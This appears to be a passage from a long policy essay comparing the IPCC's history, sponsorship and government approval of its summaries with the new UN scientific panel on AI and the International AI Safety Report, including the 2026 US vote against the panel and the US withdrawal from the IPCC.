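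Key Updates and briefs take less time to write, but they do not bring evidence to the assessors any sooner. The UN panel suggests getting evidence sooner by monitoring AI systems after release and expanding incident databases, such as those kept by the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU will also have to report serious incidents. The Australian case suggests that prompt reporting of this kind would help the panel more than faster drafting.

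### What the speed predicts

If AI assessment has to be fast because AI changes fast, its findings should come early and go out of date quickly, and governments should have less time to agree on what they mean. So far, there is evidence that numbers and reports of what AI systems have done go out of date quickly, but not that the assessors' broader judgements do. Bengio's team described much the same range of possible progress in 2026 as in 2024, and much the same disagreement about loss of control. The UN panel's main message in both July and September was a warning that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities.

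The prediction about agreement is plausible but harder to test. Delegates to the first Global Dialogue had the preliminary report for five days before their meeting began. Negotiators finished the climate convention about 20 months after the first IPCC report, and the science hardly changed in that time. AI negotiators who took as long would receive at least one new annual report, and a government that disliked the old findings could ask to wait for the new ones.

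Time matters most where experts have to extrapolate beyond what they have observed. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Bengio distinguishes between what scientists know about AI risks and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and says experts still disagree about the extrapolations. A panel can describe a break-in within two months, but it will probably need much longer to agree on what the break-in implies about systems that nobody has built. More frequent reports will not necessarily speed up that agreement.

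A good objection to this pessimism is that a fast first report can set the terms of later debate even if its numbers soon go out of date. Climate science offers some support, since the first IPCC report still used the 1979 range for warming and governments argued about what to do within it. Something similar may be happening with AI, since the UN panel has adopted the evidence dilemma from Bengio's reports. But that is weak evidence of wider influence, because Bengio co-chairs the panel.

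Governments' statements would be better evidence, but they are hard to interpret. On the day the panel released its brief, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. They had almost certainly settled the text beforehand, so the brief is unlikely to have inspired it, though the panel's July report might have contributed. The same week, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to the Center for AI Safety. The objection will look stronger if delegates to the second Global Dialogue in May 2027 are still using the panel's 2026 account of loss of control, including delegates whose governments dislike its implications.

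## Who starts, hosts and pays for the assessment

Sponsorship of an assessment can be split into four roles. The initiator proposes the assessment and persuades others to agree to it. The host provides a secretariat and a place in an existing organisation. The funder pays for staff, travel and meetings. The holder of the evidence controls the data that the experts need, so it can limit what they learn even if it never agreed to sponsor the assessment.

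| Role | Villach, 1985 | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | WMO, UNEP and ICSU | The US government, WMO and UNEP | The British government, with the countries at Bletchley | The General Assembly, on the advice of a UN advisory body |
| Host | WMO, UNEP and ICSU | WMO and UNEP | The UK AI Security Institute, with Mila | The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
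| Main funder | UNEP, for most of the scientific review | Governments, through voluntary contributions | The British government | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Holder of the evidence | Weather services, universities and public laboratories | The same | AI companies, and outsiders who test their products | The same |

UNEP helped start, host and pay for the work at Villach, which gave UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, considerable influence over what came next. Some American officials disliked that influence, which is partly why the IPCC has two hosts.

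### The UN panel's money and staff

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists four donors in its preliminary report: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy set up by eBay's founder. The secretariat writes that the panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without their money and in-kind support.

The staff list includes two people who handle fundraising and logistics, nine rapporteurs from other UN bodies such as UNESCO, and three editors from the United Nations University. The editors answer to the panel on content and to the university on administration, so that UN managers have less opportunity to influence the text.

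The panel is much better funded than the 1986 advisory group, which had no money. But it depends on donations, so it has to keep raising money, and losing even one of its four donors would noticeably reduce its budget. There is no sign that the donors have shaped the findings. Spain has been the most involved donor, since it also co-led the negotiations over the panel and offered to host its first in-person meeting.

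### Why the United States wanted an official climate panel

In 1986 a board of officials from several US agencies discussed the letter that Tolba sent to the Secretary of State after Villach. According to Agrawala, the Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department supported a climate convention, but suggested that governments first take part in an assessment to resolve the scientific disputes. But the White House thought the evidence was too weak to justify expensive policies.

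The Department of Energy objected that the Villach report was "not prepared by government officials". The department had been working on its own climate assessment and had competed with the Villach organisers for some of the same scientists. Its officials had also tried to promote their assessment at the conference, with limited success. Agrawala suspects that resentment contributed to the objection.

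The American agencies settled on an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. This gave the Department of Energy the official experts it wanted and gave the White House more time. It also brought foreign governments into a process that might lead to a convention, as the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted. The Americans proposed WMO and UNEP as joint hosts because the subject was too broad for WMO alone, but they did not want Tolba to run the assessment. He had dominated the ozone negotiations and alienated American allies in Latin America. ICSU dropped out, perhaps because a non-governmental federation was an odd host for a panel of governments.

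The United States was the main initiator of the IPCC, but it did not found the panel alone. It was the UN's largest funder, and in the spring of 1987 it persuaded WMO's governing bodies to support the idea. Officials in Washington then worked out the details. Bo Döös, a Swedish meteorologist at the American climate programme office, contributed his experience of an intergovernmental panel for a weather experiment in the 1970s. But the US government never formally sent the proposal to WMO, partly because its representative there resisted it. WMO discussed the text with UNEP instead, changed it slightly, and wrote to governments in March 1988 to ask whether they wanted to join.

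Writers disagree about the American motive. Agrawala accepts that the administration wanted to buy time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC* emphasises that officials wanted a body controlled by government-appointed representatives. A literature review on the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's website likewise describes the IPCC as an attempt to "reassert governmental control" over a process that UNEP and activist scientists had been driving. Michael Oppenheimer, who took part in the 1987 workshops, agrees in *How the IPCC Got Started*. He thinks Washington wanted to keep scientists like him from setting the agenda. Roger Pielke Jr. (2026), in *Leaving the IPCC and UNFCCC is Bad for the United States*, is more sympathetic to the officials, whom he describes as pushing back against activism that relied partly on flawed or exaggerated science.

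Agrawala's main explanation is a compromise between agencies, and it fits the record best because it also accounts for the officials who wanted a convention. Some of the other officials hoped for delay and control. Any who wanted a long delay did not get one, because the IPCC reported within two years of its first session and governments had a convention by 1992. Oppenheimer regards the convention as a result Washington did not intend.

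The initiator of an assessment may only need to believe that the process will go ahead anyway and that taking part is better than staying out, even if it does not welcome the likely findings. American officials had reason to believe this in 1987, because Tolba was already consulting on a convention.

### The American record on AI

In 2018 France and Canada proposed an International Panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC. The first Trump administration was the only G7 government to withhold support, because its officials feared that the panel would hinder innovation and duplicate work at the OECD. The plan became the Global Partnership on AI, a looser group whose experts worked on practical projects, with a secretariat at the OECD. The United States joined shortly before the launch in June 2020 and presented the partnership as a way for democracies to respond to China's use of AI. The partnership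 never became an important source of assessments, and in 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's own work on AI.

The Biden administration was more willing to work with rivals. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China and nominated an adviser to the first full International AI Safety Report. In March 2024 it led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored.

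That resolution has probably caused some confusion about the one that created the UN panel in 2025. The Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* credits the 2025 resolution to the United States, with 123 co-sponsors. That description fits the March 2024 resolution much better. The UN General Assembly's catalogue entry for the 2025 resolution lists no sponsor and gives the result as "Adopted without vote", and the United Nations identifies Spain and Costa Rica as the countries that led the negotiations, so there is no good reason to think the United States sponsored the panel.

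American policy changed again when Trump returned to office. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President J. D. Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry, and the United States declined to sign the closing statement, which about 60 countries supported. Britain did not sign it either, but kept sponsoring Bengio's report. The United States then withdrew its support for the report and nominated no adviser for the 2026 edition.

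### The vote of 12 February 2026

When the UN Secretary-General's list of 40 panel members reached the General Assembly, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The list received 117 votes in favour, including those of Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

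Lauren Lovelace, the American delegate, called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence (Associated Press in Newsday, 2026). She promised support for "like-minded nations" that worked together on AI, and criticised the selection of the members as "non-transparent".

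The panel has no power to regulate, and its terms forbid it to recommend policies, so the complaint about regulation applies more to what governments might do with its findings. The complaint about the selection is stronger, because three UN bodies had screened the candidates and delegates could only accept or reject the finished list. The worry about authoritarian influence is reasonable in principle, since governments of every kind nominated candidates and voted on the list. But the members include many scientists from democracies, and no government can edit their report.

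Ukraine made a narrower objection. It supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, an expert on AI regulation and ethics whom Russia had nominated. The Ukrainian delegate said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a managing role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this suggested a conflict of interest. Other members have worked for large companies, so that alone cannot disqualify someone. But members promise not to take instructions from any government, and that promise is harder to trust when a government owns the member's employer.

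Britain voted for the list and urged the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Such rules would help with both objections.

### The American withdrawal from the IPCC

Five weeks before that vote, in a memorandum dated 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, declares that it is against American interests to belong to, take part in or support 66 organisations, and tells federal agencies to withdraw as soon as possible. The White House called the groups "wasteful, ineffective, or harmful", according to Semafor's *US withdraws from key UN climate treaty and 65 other groups* (2026).

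Press reports of the US withdrawal from the IPCC are therefore correct, but a later president could probably send delegates again without a new treaty. Any member of the UN or WMO can take part in the IPCC, and Trump did not order the United States out of WMO or UNEP. His order does cover the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity and the United Nations University, which supplies the AI panel's editors.

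The retreat had begun a year earlier, in February 2025, when the administration kept American officials away from an IPCC session in China and NASA stopped supporting the staff of the working group on cutting emissions. American universities responded by forming an alliance to nominate authors themselves. Pielke considers the withdrawal a mistake even on the administration's own terms, because a strong IPCC serves American interests, an argument similar to the one that led Washington to propose the panel.

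The IPCC has continued without the United States, though not smoothly. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that at a meeting in Ethiopia in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time running to agree on when to publish the next reports. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that scientists working on those reports warned of a funding crunch in an open letter. By early December governments had settled a budget dispute but not the one over the reports, according to the headline of AFP's *Climate panel settles budget row but report deadlock persists* (2026). The deadlock dates from 2024, so the US withdrawal cannot have started it, but the withdrawal may well have made money tighter, because the United States had long been one of the largest contributors.

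### Public climate data and private AI data

Climate scientists could draw on observations that governments had been paying for and sharing for decades. In 1879, the heads of national weather services set up an organisation to exchange data. According to the American Institute of Physics, scientists from 67 countries later coordinated their measurements in the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, with about a billion dollars of extra public money. Some of that money paid for the measurements that showed carbon dioxide rising. Without it, the warning might have come a decade or more later.

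In 1961 President Kennedy called on countries to cooperate on weather prediction. Harry Wexler, an American official, and Victor Bugaev, a Soviet one, then organised the World Weather Watch, a permanent system for collecting and exchanging observations. By 1973 it and a related research programme could use seven satellites, four of them American and one Soviet.

The two governments wanted military data, prestige and information about each other. Their forecasters also needed each other's observations, because weather crosses borders. An AI company has much less reason to exchange test results with its competitors, and some reason to hide them.

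Private companies held some evidence on climate. By the early 1980s, Exxon's scientists were making their own projections of warming, though the company later cast doubt on such projections in public. But the IPCC's authors did not need Exxon's files, because other scientists could sample the same air and build their own climate models.

Outsiders can't examine an unreleased AI model. According to the UN panel, 91 per cent of notable models in 2025 came from the private sector, and companies often make decisions about training data, safeguards and release internally. Developers also choose most of the test results that governments see, so the panel concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, whereas medicines and aircraft undergo independent assessment.

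For example, one method for detecting dishonesty is to train a small program to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether the model is being honest. Researchers can do this with any model whose weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can be downloaded. With a closed model, independent evaluators need deeper access than most developers give them.

The figure of 91 per cent measures who builds models, not who can study them. Some companies publish their models' weights, so researchers anywhere can test those models, although they may still lack the training data. Outsiders can also find many faults in closed models just by using them. But they cannot see models still in development, internal incident records, or most data on how customers use the products. These may be the most important evidence on a question such as loss of control.

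### Does American opposition deprive the UN panel of access and influence?

The prediction is that the panel will struggle because the country with most of the leading developers opposes it. This prediction depends on several claims, some much better supported than others.

American opposition has to last, and it probably will while Trump is president. His term ends in January 2029, three weeks before the first panel members' terms do. But his first administration overcame its objections to the Global Partnership within two years, and his second administration agreed in autumn 2026 to talks with China about AI. Trump seems to object more to the UN's role than to international discussion of AI in general.

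The leading developers also have to be mostly American. American institutions produced 59 of the notable models of 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the panel. The United States also had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. The United States is clearly dominant, but China voted for the panel's members, and several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the members can study those models without help from the US government.

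The weakest claim is that American companies will follow their government's lead. The government's vote against the panel's members does not forbid companies to talk to them. Several American developers supplied reviewers for the 2026 edition of Bengio's report, although their government had stayed out of it. But commenting on a draft is a much smaller commitment than opening internal records, which companies have their own reasons to keep closed, including trade secrets and the risk of lawsuits. If these are the main obstacles, the panel would have poor access even with American support. Government opposition would still matter, because a supportive government could press companies to disclose more, or require it by law.

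The panel has two American members. Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota works on data mining and high-performance computing. Martha Palmer, who has retired from the University of Colorado, studies how computers can represent the meaning of sentences. They bring expertise, but they cannot speak for their government or give colleagues access to a company's files.

Some members from other countries are closer to the industry. Silvio Savarese, whom the panel lists under Italy, has led AI research at the American software company Salesforce, and Joëlle Barral, listed under France, has worked for Google DeepMind. People with this background know what records companies keep and therefore what to ask for, though they presumably cannot share anything confidential.

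A more serious objection is that the IPCC survived when American support for it also weakened, during Trump's first term. France promised to cover any gap in its funding, and the panel completed its sixth assessment. But the IPCC was almost 30 years old when that support weakened, and it had a large network of authors. The AI panel has existed for less than a year, and its future is not yet secure.

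An American administration would also hurt the IPCC more if it stopped collecting or sharing climate data than if it stayed away from the panel's meetings. The US government pays for many of the satellites that observe the climate, and one of its agencies runs the Mauna Loa observatory. The AI panel already faces a similar lack of data, because it has never had reliable access to the companies' evidence.

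Influence is harder to predict than access. The United States helped to create the IPCC, but Pielke points out that Congress has refused for more than 30 years to turn the climate convention into binding domestic obligations. American sponsorship was not enough to make American politicians act on the IPCC's findings, so the lack of it may reduce the AI panel's influence in Washington less than the prediction assumes. The panel's more likely readers are the many governments that use American AI systems but cannot examine them. They could use its findings to decide what to buy or what to require of companies that sell in their countries.

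The panel will probably survive American opposition, rely heavily on what developers have chosen to publish, and have little effect on US policy while Trump is in office. Its May 2027 report will partly test these predictions. If much of its information about the newest models comes from unpublished records that American companies gave the panel, the prediction about reliance on published material will have been wrong.

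## What government control of the text does to a report

Governments can influence an assessment by choosing its authors, setting its outline and timetable, commenting on drafts, and approving the summary. Arguments about an "IPCC for AI" usually concern approval of the summary, but a government that controls the outline can keep a subject out of a report before drafting begins.

| Point of control | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
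|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Governments nominate candidates, and a bureau that governments elect selects the authors | Britain chose the chair, and independent experts write | The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them |
| Outline | Governments approve it | The chair and his advisers set it after consulting others | The Assembly set the broad subject, and the panel decides the rest |
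| Drafts | Experts and governments comment | Government nominees, researchers, companies and civil society groups comment | The resolution gives governments no role |
| Summary | Governments approve each sentence | The writers decide | The panel decides |
| Timetable | Governments agree on it by consensus | Each edition has come out before a summit | The Assembly requires one report a year, and the panel chooses when to issue briefs |

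Governments have some control over the IPCC at all five points. They decided on the UN panel's members and calendar and left almost everything else to the experts, though some governments wanted more say. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says the developing countries he represented wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration. Rich countries strongly opposed any such link.

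Governments also could not agree on detailed operating rules for the UN panel, which gave it some of its freedom. Its co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own rules for preparing reports and handling conflicts of interest, whereas in the IPCC a plenary of all member states decides these.

### How governments approve an IPCC summary

Approval is the last of several exchanges between governments and authors. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes these exchanges, drawing on the research literature, participants' accounts and her own observation of IPCC sessions between 2014 and 2022. Officials and academics first draft an outline, and governments go through its chapter titles and bullet points. Some oil-producing countries have objected to the term "fossil fuel" at this stage, to draw attention away from the main cause of warming. But the outline still leaves authors considerable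 freedom, and they write their drafts without delegates present.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental meetings, describes three rounds of review, the first by experts, the second by experts and governments, and the third by governments alone. Authors learn from the comments which sentences governments are likely to dispute. They check that the research supports each of those sentences, and may drop a statement that a government would refuse to accept. De Pryck calls this self-censorship. It makes the effect of approval hard to measure, because anyone who compares the text before and after the final session will miss what authors had already removed.

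The final session usually takes a week, or two weeks online. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing the authors, who sit on a podium, and go through the draft line by line with every change marked. A sentence passes if nobody objects. If a few delegations object, the chair can send them into a "huddle", an informal talk at the back of the room or in the corridor. If many object, the chair can set up a contact group, a formal meeting in a separate room that may last for days. Two delegates run it, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and both must stay neutral. The smaller group then brings its wording back to the full meeting for approval.

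When no wording satisfies everyone, the summary can record the disagreement, for example in a footnote, but delegates dislike seeing their country named there and generally ask for a note in the minutes instead. Governments can also agree to delete the disputed sentence.

The authors have something close to a veto over errors. According to De Pryck, governments cannot change a statement without the authors' consent unless they are prepared to expose the IPCC to severe criticism. But the authors have no similar power to stop governments from deleting a true statement, and have to rely on persuasion or threats. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the 2014 synthesis report, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, which made the delegates "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides agreed on a text the next day.

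All this applies only to the summary. Governments "accept" the long chapters behind it, meaning they consider each one a comprehensive and balanced account but have not negotiated its wording. A finding that governments delete from the summary can therefore remain available to other scientists in the chapter, though most ministers will not see it there.

### The UN panel's independence

The members of the UN panel write in their preliminary report that they "exercised full discretion over the inclusion of the content". The report does not represent the views of any government or of the UN. The members describe their agreement with the findings as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning not unanimous. Digital Watch's *UN warns of urgency in shaping responsible AI governance* reports that António Guterres told them at the panel's first meeting that they would work independently of governments,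 companies and the UN.

The UN General Assembly supported this independence with some rules. Members must keep their disclosures of financial, professional and personal interests up to date, UN employees cannot serve, and donors' contributions must be public. But the resolution has no rule for who should judge a conflict of interest once a member discloses it, or for when a member should stay out of a discussion. This gap matters because, by Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

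Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish each member's declaration and set up a standing committee with rules on when members must withdraw. The IPCC already has a committee that reviews authors' disclosures, though it keeps them confidential. The UN panel could copy the IPCC's committee without giving governments any say over the text.

Governments also keep some indirect influence, because members who want the Assembly to continue the panel have a reason to avoid offending too many delegations. Nothing in the preliminary report suggests that this has affected the text, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

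### Studies of what approval changes

Critics often say that delegates ruin a clear text. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) tested part of this claim by comparing the readability of IPCC summaries with that of other professionally edited assessment summaries, and by following one IPCC summary through the whole revision process.

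The IPCC summaries were as readable as the others on several measures. Some, but not all, became easier to read during government review and approval. In the summary that Mach and colleagues followed, most of the revisions linked to governments came before the final session, when authors were responding to comments. These revisions mostly concerned clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. Changes during the session were more about policy relevance, fuller lists of examples and nuances of expert judgement.

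This is good evidence that approval does not usually make the prose worse. It is weaker evidence about the content, because reading-ease formulas generally measure the length of words and sentences, and would not detect that a vague short sentence had replaced a precise one. The detailed history also covers only one summary. Christopher Field, who co-wrote the study, had served on the IPCC's bureau and has praised approval sessions in print, so he was hardly neutral, although that does not make the measurements wrong.

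*Defogging Climate Change Communication*, whose authors include a lead author of an IPCC chapter on health, is less favourable, suggesting that repeated rounds of criticism may lead writers to avoid clear statements. Both views could be right, since IPCC summaries could be no harder to read than similar documents but still too hard for many of their readers.

The best-known case of lost content dates from April 2014, when governments met in Berlin to approve the summary on cutting emissions and removed a graph from the draft. The graph showed greenhouse gas emissions for countries grouped by income, including how fast emissions were rising in countries that had become richer since the 1992 climate convention, such as China. The convention had put heavier duties on a fixed list of mostly rich countries, and negotiators for the coming Paris Agreement could have used the graph to argue that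 the newly richer countries should do more. Governments also clashed over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. Some authors complained that policymakers had in effect written the summary themselves.

That July, three groups of IPCC authors discussed the episode in *Science* (Pidcock 2014, *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*). David Victor and colleagues regretted the loss and thought readers should pay more attention to the chapters and technical summaries, which governments do not negotiate line by line. Navroz Dubash and colleagues pointed out that any way of grouping countries has political implications. Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the working group, and his colleague Jan Minx compared scientists to mapmakers and politicians to navigators.

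Dubash has a point, because a graph of past emissions would have suggested a different answer about who should pay than a graph based on current income. But governments cut the breakdown from the summary rather than adding a second graph for balance, although it remained in the full report.

Governments sometimes approve text that some of them opposed. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to the carbon budget, the idea that warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea reached policymakers, recounts that the chapter's authors had heard about the opposition in advance and made sure they could back up each sentence. Governments did approve the carbon budget, reportedly as the last part of the summary.

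De Pryck studied the approval of the 2014 synthesis report ethnographically, by closely observing how participants behaved. She describes such sessions as a lot of arguing and compromise and some bargaining, with a small group of countries doing most of the talking. She thinks most government comments make the text clearer, and some give authors a useful "reality check". Political comments tend to concern sentences that could affect a country's position in negotiations. Some of these disputes seem almost pointless to outsiders. In 2023, according to Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting*, China tried to remove a sentence on how quickly emissions had to fall but accepted the same figures in a chart.

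Governments are not the only source of caution in IPCC reports. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They pointed to projections that had turned out too low, and blamed professional norms such as restraint and scepticism, which make a false alarm more embarrassing than an understatement. If they are right, removing the government delegates will not by itself make experts blunt. The argument is harder to apply to AI, because there is no long record of official projections to check, and critics accuse AI experts of exaggeration more often than of understatement.

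### The deadlock over the seventh assessment

Governments can delay an IPCC report without disputing its text. In the first six assessment cycles, they took between 7 and 23 months to agree on publication dates. The seventh cycle began in July 2023, and by December 2026, 41 months later, they still had not agreed. Robert Vautard, a French scientist who co-chairs one of the working groups, said such decisions normally take "a matter of minutes", according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026).

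The dispute is about the global stocktake, a review of collective progress that governments carry out every five years under the Paris Agreement. The next one ends in November 2028. Dozens of countries want all three main reports ready by then. Others, including India, Saudi Arabia and Russia, want the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to come out in 2029.

Supporters of later dates say scientists in poorer countries need more time to publish research the reports could cite, and that governments there could not properly review several drafts at once. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, notes that the faster schedule would allow less than three years from the selection of authors in August 2025 to the end of the stocktake's technical phase. Supporters of the faster schedule reply that it is no more rushed than the fifth assessment, and suspect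 that oil producers want to avoid pressure to cut emissions.

Both motives are probably present. Kenya, which has no obvious interest in protecting oil exports, also wants more time. But the group of least developed countries, which the slower schedule is supposed to help, has warned that delay could keep the latest science out of the stocktake. Zambia suggested meeting the 2028 deadline with safeguards for developing countries, such as reviews that do not overlap, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions*. De Pryck told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some comments about inclusion are legitimate.

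In October 2026, delegates in Addis Ababa reduced the possible schedules to four. Governments would approve the last of the three reports in September 2028 under the fastest schedule and in July 2029 under the slowest. Those dates are only ten months apart, but the stocktake falls between them.

The deadlock has not yet stopped the writing. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, said in the spring that the science had not been delayed, but he wanted a decision by the end of the year because the proposed schedules diverge during 2027. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that the 2027 budget allows work to continue. News.at's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten* reports that the dates are due to be discussed again in Singapore in March 2027.

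Consensus gives a small country a veto only if it can afford to keep someone at the meeting. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* reports that 124 member countries sent delegates to the 2025 session in Hangzhou, so 71 of the IPCC's 195 members were absent. The session overran by more than 30 hours, and some small delegations left before the final decisions.

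An AI panel could have government approval without this problem. The UN General Assembly's terms for the AI panel require an annual report, so governments do not have to agree on the date each time. Tucker and colleagues worry that this ties the panel to a political calendar it does not control. The concern is fair, but the IPCC's experience suggests a fixed political deadline is safer than one governments can keep reopening.

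### Two predictions about an independent panel

In their paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Pouget and colleagues expected a large government role to give scientific conclusions political legitimacy and to strengthen policymakers' will to act. Someone who accepts this could argue that the UN panel will have little influence:

1. Governments that negotiate a text feel bound by it, and find it costly to dispute later.
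2. Governments that had no part in a text are not bound in this way.
3. An assessment needs to bind governments if it is to affect what they do.
4. No government negotiated the UN panel's text, so governments will ignore it whenever it is inconvenient.

Some evidence supports the claim that negotiating a text binds governments. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026) write in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* that negotiators in the UN climate talks do not usually question the approved summaries. People who have worked in the IPCC tend to agree. The Center for Global Development discussed what a planned panel on drug-resistant infections could learn from the IPCC with authors, officials and a former government delegate. Its study, *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), concludes that those who must act on knowledge need to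 take part in assessing it. The people consulted know the process well, but they cannot show what would have happened without government approval of the text.

Governments have also broken the norm. In October 2018 the United States joined the consensus on the summary of the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming, but had the minutes record that joining did not mean endorsing all its findings. At the climate conference that December, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report. Approval also commits delegates to the text more than it informs their colleagues. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* found that British members of parliament underestimated how soon global emissions must peak, although their government had approved the summaries.

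The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an assessment needs to bind governments. The UN's committee on atomic radiation has long been influential, although governments do not approve its findings. Even for the IPCC, some of the benefit of approval comes from outside the negotiations, as campaigners have used the approved summaries as evidence in lawsuits against governments, which can hardly dismiss a text they agreed to. A court could still consider a report from the UN's AI panel, but a government's lawyers would be freer to contest it.

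The opposite prediction is that an independent panel will be clearer and quicker:

1. Delegates weaken or remove findings that could hurt their countries.
2. Negotiating and reviewing a text with governments takes time.
3. Experts who are free of delegates will use that freedom to write plainly and publish early.

The approval session takes only a week or two of a five-to-seven-year cycle, so abolishing it would save little time. Government reviews take longer, and disputes over outlines and dates take longer still. But most of the cycle is spent reading and writing, and the UN panel is quick mainly because its reports are short.

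The evidence on how government control affects clarity is better. In 2014 governments would not let an IPCC summary show emissions even by broad income group. The UN panel's executive summary names the United States and China in its figures on how unevenly computing power is spread. It also warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could lead to "authoritarian capture", a phrase that would probably not survive a session in which any government could object. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the IPCC. No treaty yet makes a country pay according to its share of computing power, so delegates would have had less reason to fight over these figures than they did over emissions in 2014.

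Delegates did not control the report's text, but parts of it are still unclear. It does not address whether existing systems could cause a loss of control, and only the members can be responsible for that omission.

The two predictions are compatible, since a report can be clear and early but also easy for governments to disown. People who disagree about whether to copy the IPCC often disagree about which of these qualities matters most.

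### Where the aims conflict

In 2003 David Cash, Ronald Mitchell and colleagues (including Jill Jäger, who had been at Villach) argued that knowledge is more likely to influence decisions if the people concerned see it as salient, credible and legitimate. Knowledge is salient if it answers decision-makers' questions in time for them to use the answers. It is credible if its evidence and arguments meet scientific standards, and legitimate if people think its producers treated their interests and views fairly. Efforts to improve one of these qualities often damage another.

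A panel assessing AI can give governments some say in its report and still keep the report credible. Governments can suggest questions for the outline, which makes the report more salient and legitimate and does little harm to its credibility as long as they cannot strike out a subject. They can also comment on drafts, which may catch errors and show authors what a finding means in a country they do not know, and the authors can publish their replies. United Nations University (2025) likewise recommends that scientific panels stay independent and avoid prescribing policy, but make their work directly usable for decisions.

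The qualities do conflict over the final wording. Letting a government block a sentence gives it more reason to think the process was fair, but scientists who see the sentence removed have less reason to trust the summary. This is difficult partly because credibility depends on the reader. A government that suspects that the authors are biased may find a text more credible after its own experts have questioned it.

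Governments also disagree about how long a report should take. Scientists and officials with few resources need longer to take part, but a report that waits for them may arrive too late to use. This is the main disagreement behind the IPCC's deadlock, and it would be worse for AI, where some findings go out of date within months. Conflict over wording may be milder for AI for now, but it would probably grow if governments began to negotiate limits on AI, because sentences in a report could then harm their interests.

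Morse, Trager and Lall looked for a compromise in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), while governments were still negotiating the panel's terms. Their submission, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), would have let an Advisory Council change the report's language if two-thirds of its members agreed. The council would also have approved the final text, by consensus if possible and otherwise by the same majority, with notes of dissent.

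A two-thirds rule would have prevented a handful of governments from blocking a report, as they can in the IPCC. But governments that lost the vote would not have felt bound by the result, which would have defeated part of the purpose of approval. A large majority could also have voted a mistake into the text unless the experts kept a veto over errors. The rule would have worked best for a report that made most governments slightly uncomfortable, and worst for one that a major AI power rejected outright.

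### The objection to any "IPCC for AI"

Supporters of an "IPCC for AI" do not all want the same thing. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wanted to take inspiration from the IPCC but asked for an "independent, expert-led" body. The IPCC does not fit that description, and the UN panel comes closer to it.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, an extract from a column written after the Bletchley summit, rejects the idea altogether. The institute, an American think tank that generally opposes regulation, argues that the IPCC emphasises risks and plays down uncertainties and positive trends, that scientists face pressure to conform, and that governments can fill author teams with people who share their politics. It says an AI panel would repeat these faults and might eventually help decide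 which models companies could sell. It saw the Bletchley agreement on testing new models as a foundation for a system in which companies would need government permission to sell them.

The fear of regulation resembles the American complaint about the UN panel and has the same answer, that any rules would have to come from governments. Governments can also regulate without a panel, as the EU did before this one existed. The complaint about pessimism is hard to reconcile with the record of government approval, since in the clearest known interventions delegates removed or softened inconvenient findings. It could still be true of the authors' own drafts, although Brysse and colleagues found the opposite tendency.

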